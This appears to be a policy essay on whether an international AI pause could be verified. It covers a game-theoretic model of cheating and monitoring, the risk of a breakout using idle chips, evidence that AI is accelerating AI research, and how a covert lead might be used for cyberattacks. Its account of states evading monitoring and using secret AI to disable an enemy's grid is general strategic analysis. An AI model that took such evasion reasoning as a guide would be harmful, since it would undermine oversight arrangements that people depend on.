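Gan models when cheating on a pause would be worthwhile. A leading country and a follower six months behind it agree to stop developing AI. Each values its survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one side gets ahead. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent if both countries pause, 20 per cent if one develops AI and 40 per cent if both do.

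| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advances while the other pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Pauses, as does the other | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Races the other | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing its AI no matter what the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. With monitoring, a country that detects cheating in time can restart its development, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If the chance of timely detection is 32 per cent, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5, the same as from complying.

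So a 32 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater could gain only 0.7 more than it gets by complying and could lose 1.5. As with any arms control agreement, deterrence fails if a government misjudges the odds or likes to gamble. Reducing the chance of successful cheating from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the most that either country would pay for in the model.

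Gan chose these values for illustration, and no evidence shows what survival or control is worth to a government. If control were worth 40 rather than 4, deterrence would require a 66 per cent chance of timely detection. With these risks of catastrophe, the required chance can never exceed 70 per cent, because a country that complies still expects half of the control. A government that expected its rival to end up with all of the control would be much harder to deter.

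In the model, a follower that starts six months behind a paused leader needs 12 months to catch up. At first it gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. But compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, so a secret effort that begins later has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Detections needed per month of cheating | Payoff after monitoring costs |
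|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time is how long the other country has to respond. As it shrinks, monitoring has to work faster and costs more. At month 18.9, the payoff from cooperating falls to 1.0, which is no better than racing, so the agreement is no longer worthwhile.

That date moves a lot when the inputs change. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost. The United States and China might find it easier to agree while one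 is clearly ahead.

In the model, catch-up time shrinks during the pause, but this also depends on the cheater being able to use new chips. A covert project under Plan A could not get them, because inspectors would be watching the chip factories. With a fixed stock of chips, its catch-up time would not shrink. Gan's result therefore applies best to a government that secretly misuses data centres it has declared.

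Even a follower that catches up may not win. Gan considers what happens if the leader ignores the cheating and waits out a 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader after a year, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace. Once the leader restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that beats top experts, in month 39.6. Cheating would therefore be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, which would last at least two years, to do lasting damage.

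### The danger of idle chips

In Gan's example, the leader's compute grows 64-fold while it waits, so it recovers quickly, making progress in less than four months that would otherwise have taken 18. Davidson objects to Plan A because a cheater could use idle chips in the same way.

Plan A holds back dangerous software from about 2030 but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Companies may study banned algorithms but not use them. A government that broke out of the agreement using its declared data centres would have an enormous stock of chips and a published list of methods to try. Using the AI Futures Project's estimate, Davidson calculates that an intelligence explosion would then run 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040.

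A reader of the repost of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that some steps take time no matter how many chips a project has. If an experiment takes a week to show results, more compute will not speed it up. The table shows how long an intelligence explosion would last if one in 2030 would have taken a year. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of the work cannot go any faster.

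| Year of breakout | Davidson's figures | Square root of compute | Davidson's figures, with a tenth of the work at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 15 days | 5 weeks | 7 weeks |
| 2040 | 14 hours | 4 days | 5 weeks |

The reply greatly changes the most alarming figure, but seven weeks would still be very little time to respond, given that the argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years.

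Plan A tries to deal with this by making each country's data centres easy for the other to destroy. The United States would put almost all of its data centres in Mongolia, and China would put almost all of its data centres in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other side. Davidson doubts that governments could detect a breakout and carry out the threat within days. A cheater might copy its new system to a safe place first.

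He is even less sure that they would want to. If the United States cheated, China could destroy American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. China would then have to rely on reserve chips kept from before the agreement, leaving it with a tenth of America's compute instead of more than half. To stop the United States from rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of both economies. Fred Iklé's question about what comes after detection would be harder to answer than it was for nuclear weapons.

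The payoffs above assume fairly mild risks, but in the scenario behind Gan's model, a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the follower has no response to fear and no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. A government that is more afraid of AI has more reason to sign an agreement, but it may also be less willing to enforce one by racing.

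Davidson suggests freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly instead. That would leave fewer idle chips for a breakout, but it would make hidden chips more important. If open research had 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 100 million, a covert project with 500,000 would have a tenth as many and run at about a third of the open pace. Better software would also leak to the project more easily than chips would. Davidson would reduce this problem by favouring methods that work only with huge amounts of compute. He leans towards freezing chips but is not sure that it is safer.

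### Whether AI already speeds up AI research

The best evidence that AI research has begun to accelerate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, reading internal data and interviewing staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was an internal index that combines many tests. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

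METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the extra speed. If so, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's contribution (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR itself stressed that this guess is a weak point. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a program can check, which may be where AI helps most. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but the public report leaves out the supporting evidence.

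Other companies' results are mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company had an AI "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also cautioned that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of coding and experiments. The November follow-up showed very uneven results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of difficult coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

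In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI was writing most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect is recent or still small.

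A speed-up of 1.7 times would raise the pace of a small covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents from 7 to only 12 per cent of normal open research, so a one-year lead would still take about eight years to build. Running AI agents also takes chips. Some people at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and a covert project would have to take that compute away from its experiments. But it could avoid a great deal of training by stealing a finished model.

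The trend matters more than the current figure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate, so it shares that estimate's uncertainties.

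If the forecast is right, the AI Futures Project's figure of more than a decade is already out of date. Plan A assumed that AI would automate coding in 2030. Under the forecast, an agreement signed in 2029 would begin well after AI had automated coding, and a covert project might need a year or two to finish the work. If progress at Google DeepMind is a better guide, governments have more time.

### Turning a secret lead into an advantage

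To benefit from its AI, a covert project would still have to put it to use. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI may automate much of AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones.

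Secrecy would make those obstacles worse. A government could not use a hidden system throughout its factories, hospitals and ministries without thousands of people learning about it. Generals would be reluctant to rely on a system their forces had never trained with. A state that wanted a stronger economy or a better army from AI would do better to develop it openly, within the agreement's limits.

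But a small team could use a secret system to find flaws in an enemy's software, read its communications or prepare to disable its power grid. Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to be strongest at software tasks like these, because the team can check the results. The two-year lead in Gan's example would be long enough to prepare such an attack, though probably too short to rebuild an army or an economy around AI in secret. The attack would reveal that the attacker had something new, and it would be decisive only if the victim could not recover and retaliate. Assuming that a country with nuclear-armed submarines at sea could not retaliate would be a very large risk.
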